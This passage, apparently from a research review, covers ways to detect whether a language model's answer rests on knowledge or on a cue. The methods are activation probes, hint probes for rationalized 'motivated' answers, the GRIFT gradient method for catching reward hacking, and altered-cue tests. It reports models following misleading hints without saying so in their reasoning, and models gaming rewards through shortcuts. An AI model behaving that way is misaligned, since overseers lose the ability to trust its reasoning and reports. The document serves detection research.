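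When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe's confidence in one option was above 90% before the model had written any reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 solutions to MMLU questions, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never fell below that. Changes of direction, such as reconsidering a step, were less than half as common in these solutions as in the others (0.020 per step compared with 0.045).

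The researchers measured how far the text lagged behind the activations by comparing how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes differed by 0.417 on MMLU but by only 0.012 on graduate science questions, where the text revealed the answer at about the same pace as the activations. Forced answers, which require only token probabilities, gave similar differences of 0.505 and 0.010.

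The probe's main advantage is therefore that it needs less computation. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence, which takes n + 1 runs for a solution with n sentences, while a probe needs only one. They found that confidence usually jumps at a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition problems, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

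They also tested whether the reasoning before the jump mattered. When they altered 20% of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after it. This is evidence that the answer depended on the earlier calculation. But they had excluded problems the model could solve without reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about answers a model settles on at the start.

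Like forced answers, these probes don't show whether an early commitment comes from recall or from a heuristic.

### Probing for the effect of a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested a situation closer to the lupus case. They gave three open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They called an answer "motivated" if the model gave the hinted answer only when it saw the hint, and "aligned" if it gave the same answer both times. They trained probes to separate these groups, leaving out responses that openly mentioned an expert's hint or a metadata hint.

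After the reasoning, the probes separated motivated from aligned answers better than GPT-5 nano did by reading the full text. Before any reasoning, they distinguished cases that would become motivated from all other cases, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82. The hint had some effect that the text didn't reveal.

Correctness could explain part of the first result. Suppose a model is right on 80% of four-option questions, and the researchers hint at each option in turn. Aligned answers are then right 80% of the time. If the model is equally likely to follow every hint that contradicts its answer, motivated answers are right only about 7% of the time, because most of those hints are wrong. A perfect error detector would therefore separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.87, even if it detected no influence from the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave the difference between correct and misleading hints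 to future work.

Their other probe recovered which option the hint had named with more than 86% accuracy in Qwen and Gemma, even when the model didn't follow the hint. A detector therefore has to find evidence that the hint influenced the answer, beyond evidence that it was present.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a control for this, which is to repeat the test with scrambled cue labels. The study looked for a direction in a model's activations that represented the cue and affected how the model later explained its answer. In the most promising case, the direction predicted the cue almost perfectly, and changing it clearly affected the explanation. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which cue the model had seen.

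### Gradient fingerprints

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) introduced GRIFT, a method that uses gradients instead of activations. A gradient is the direction in which training would change a model's parameters to make a response more probable. Two responses can have the same probability but different gradients.

A toy model with two weights shows how. Suppose the score gap in favour of "Danube" is

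gap = w₁ × fame + w₂ × length

where both weights are 4. In one question only fame favours the Danube (fame = 1, length = 0), and in another only length does (fame = 0, length = 1). The gap is 4 and the probability 0.982 both times. The gradient of the log-probability is (1 − p) times the inputs, so it is (0.018, 0) in the first question and (0, 0.018) in the second. Scaled to length 1, these become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are as different as two such fingerprints can be. A real network mixes its inputs far more, so the separation is a matter for experiment.

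GRIFT works in four steps:

1. Choose the five layers where the network's internal representation changes most, and attach a small set of extra parameters to them.
2. Compute the gradient of the whole response's log-probability with respect to those parameters.
3. Compress it to 1,024 numbers and scale it to length 1.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters, then have a strong language model read 16 responses from each to decide which cluster contains the shortcuts.

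For maths and code, the researchers followed the TRACE study in planting hints and then swapping in wrong ones, to separate right answers reached by a shortcut from those reached without one. Because both groups contain only right answers, error detection can't explain the result.

Early in training on maths, GRIFT had an F1 score of 0.77, compared with 0.65 for clustering the activations from the same layers and at most 0.53 for TRACE. On code, GRIFT scored about 0.8 and TRACE about 0.6. The two groups' responses had similar lengths on maths, so length probably doesn't explain GRIFT's advantage there. A third test, on logic questions, is less relevant because GPT-5 supplied the labels by judging whether the written reasoning was sound.

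GRIFT's F1 score on maths fell to 0.16 once more than 90% of responses were shortcuts, because its clustering method tends to form groups of similar size. The clusters also mixed honest responses with shortcuts. On code, the language model judged at least 94% of the responses it read from the better cluster to be honest, but swapping the hints put the honest share at 55% to 59%, compared with about 9% in the other cluster. GRIFT also took nearly three minutes per response in the logic test. The study didn't compare it with ConfLens or test it on heuristics that a model had learned within a subject.

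### Changing only the cue

The most direct test of the lupus answer is to ask again with the same blood tests but change the sentence about the neighbour to say that the neighbour has a new job. The table shows invented numbers for two patients.

| | Probability of "lupus" with the cue | Probability without it | Change in log-probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
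| Patient B | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.59 | 5.3 |

The two answers look the same when the prompt mentions the neighbour's illness. If that cue is removed, the model still diagnoses lupus in patient A but probably not in patient B, whose diagnosis depended mostly on the cue.

The last column uses log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], because log-probability can rise very little when the probability is already near 1. If a cue raises a probability from 0.98 to 0.999, the log-probability rises by only 0.02, but the log-odds rise by 3.0.

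Comparing a question with and without a cue can be informative where a single probability isn't, because the difference removes whatever the two versions share. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the probability was 0.88 both for an answer from knowledge alone and for one from a strong cue that overrode contrary knowledge. Removing the cue leaves the first at 0.88 and lowers the second to 0.12. A common answer word or an easy question adds the same amount to the gap between the two answers' scores in both versions, so its effect cancels. Training that multiplies every gap also multiplies the difference, so it's safer to compare differences within one model than between models.

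Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, made the case for measuring probabilities instead of counting changed answers. A shift from 49% to 51% can change the answer, while one from 1% to 49% may not, although it is 24 times as large. They add up the change over all the options:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after the edit. If "lupus" falls from 0.98 to 0.20 and one other diagnosis rises by the same amount, the TVD is 0.78.

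Several studies have since used such differences. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) took questions that the models had answered correctly and added cues that suggested a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B". They measured how much each cue raised the probability of the wrong option, before and after the last stage of reinforcement learning. The effect was larger after that stage in 12 of 13 comparisons, but confidence on the questions without cues showed no reliable change. The probabilities without cues therefore did not reveal that the models had become easier to mislead.

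*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) offers similar evidence about written reasoning. It measured how much an answer depended on the chain of thought, for example by adding mistakes to the reasoning and recording how much the answer's log-probability changed. Across languages, this dependence correlated with the model's confidence in its answers, at an average of 0.47 in absolute value. The correlation was only 0.06 between individual answers in the same language, so the probability of a single answer showed almost nothing about how much that answer relied on the reasoning.

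The test can also work without token probabilities. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) estimated log-odds by sampling answers 200 times with a hint and 200 times without. When the hint was that a professor thought an option was wrong, that option's log-odds fell by an average of 3.1 in a Qwen model, enough to lower a probability from 0.50 to 0.04. With 200 samples of each version, the standard error of the difference between the two estimated probabilities is at most 0.05.

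A sound test needs controls. Eftekharizadeh's models chose the wrong option about 22% of the time without a cue, so the raw rate with a cue would have overstated the cue's effect. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which studies how irrelevant numbers pull a model's estimates up or down, averages over different orders of the options to remove the effect of a preference for position. Researchers should also compare the cue's effect with that of a neutral edit of similar length.

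The model also has to reason from scratch after each edit. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that a hint's influence usually builds up gradually over the chain of thought. For example, hinted models wrote "Wait" 30% less often. If researchers delete the hint but keep the reasoning it shaped, that reasoning can still lead to the hinted answer, making the hint seem to have had little effect.

Even a careful version of the test measures only how much a cue influences an answer, not everything that produced it. Suppose knowledge and a cue each add 4 to the gap. Removing the cue lowers the answer's probability only from 0.9997 to 0.98. The cue influenced the model, but the model would have given the same answer without it, so calling that answer "heuristic" would be misleading.

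The test is also harder to apply to a learned cue such as the Danube's fame. Replacing the names with "River A" and "River B" and giving both lengths in the prompt would remove the cue, but it would then test how the model compares numbers it is given rather than numbers it has to recall.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access | Cost per answer | Must the cue be known? | What it detects |
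|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Log-probabilities | Almost none | No | Likely errors |
| Stated confidence | Text | One short reply | No | Likely errors, unreliably |
| Probe after the answer | Activations | One run, after training the probe | No | Whether the model will reject its answer |
| Commitment probe | Activations | One run, after training the probe | No | When the model settles on an answer |
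| Hint probe | Activations | One run, after training the probe | Yes, to label the training examples | Answers that changed because of a hint |
| GRIFT | Parameters and gradients | Nearly three minutes in one test | No, but someone must recognise shortcuts in a few examples | Groups of responses with similar gradients |
| Altered cue | Log-probabilities, or text with many samples | At least two runs, or hundreds of samples | Yes | How much the cue moved the answer |

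When a closed model returns only text, researchers can either use its stated confidence or run the altered-cue test with repeated samples. The altered-cue test gives much better evidence about heuristics, but only about cues that someone has thought to change.

Researchers with full access to the model could alter cues to label which answers depend on them, train a probe on those labels, and then apply the probe to questions where nobody has identified a cue. This would work only if different cues produce similar patterns inside the network.

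Gupta and colleagues found some evidence that different cues act through the same attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They tested four types of cue, including a suggested answer and a false claim that the model had already chosen an option. In three models, resetting eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cues had changed, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. In two models, resetting heads chosen without using one type of cue still reversed 60% to 98% of the changes caused by that type. But all four cues were text in the prompt that pointed to an option. A river's fame is stored in the model's parameters, and it may act through different heads.
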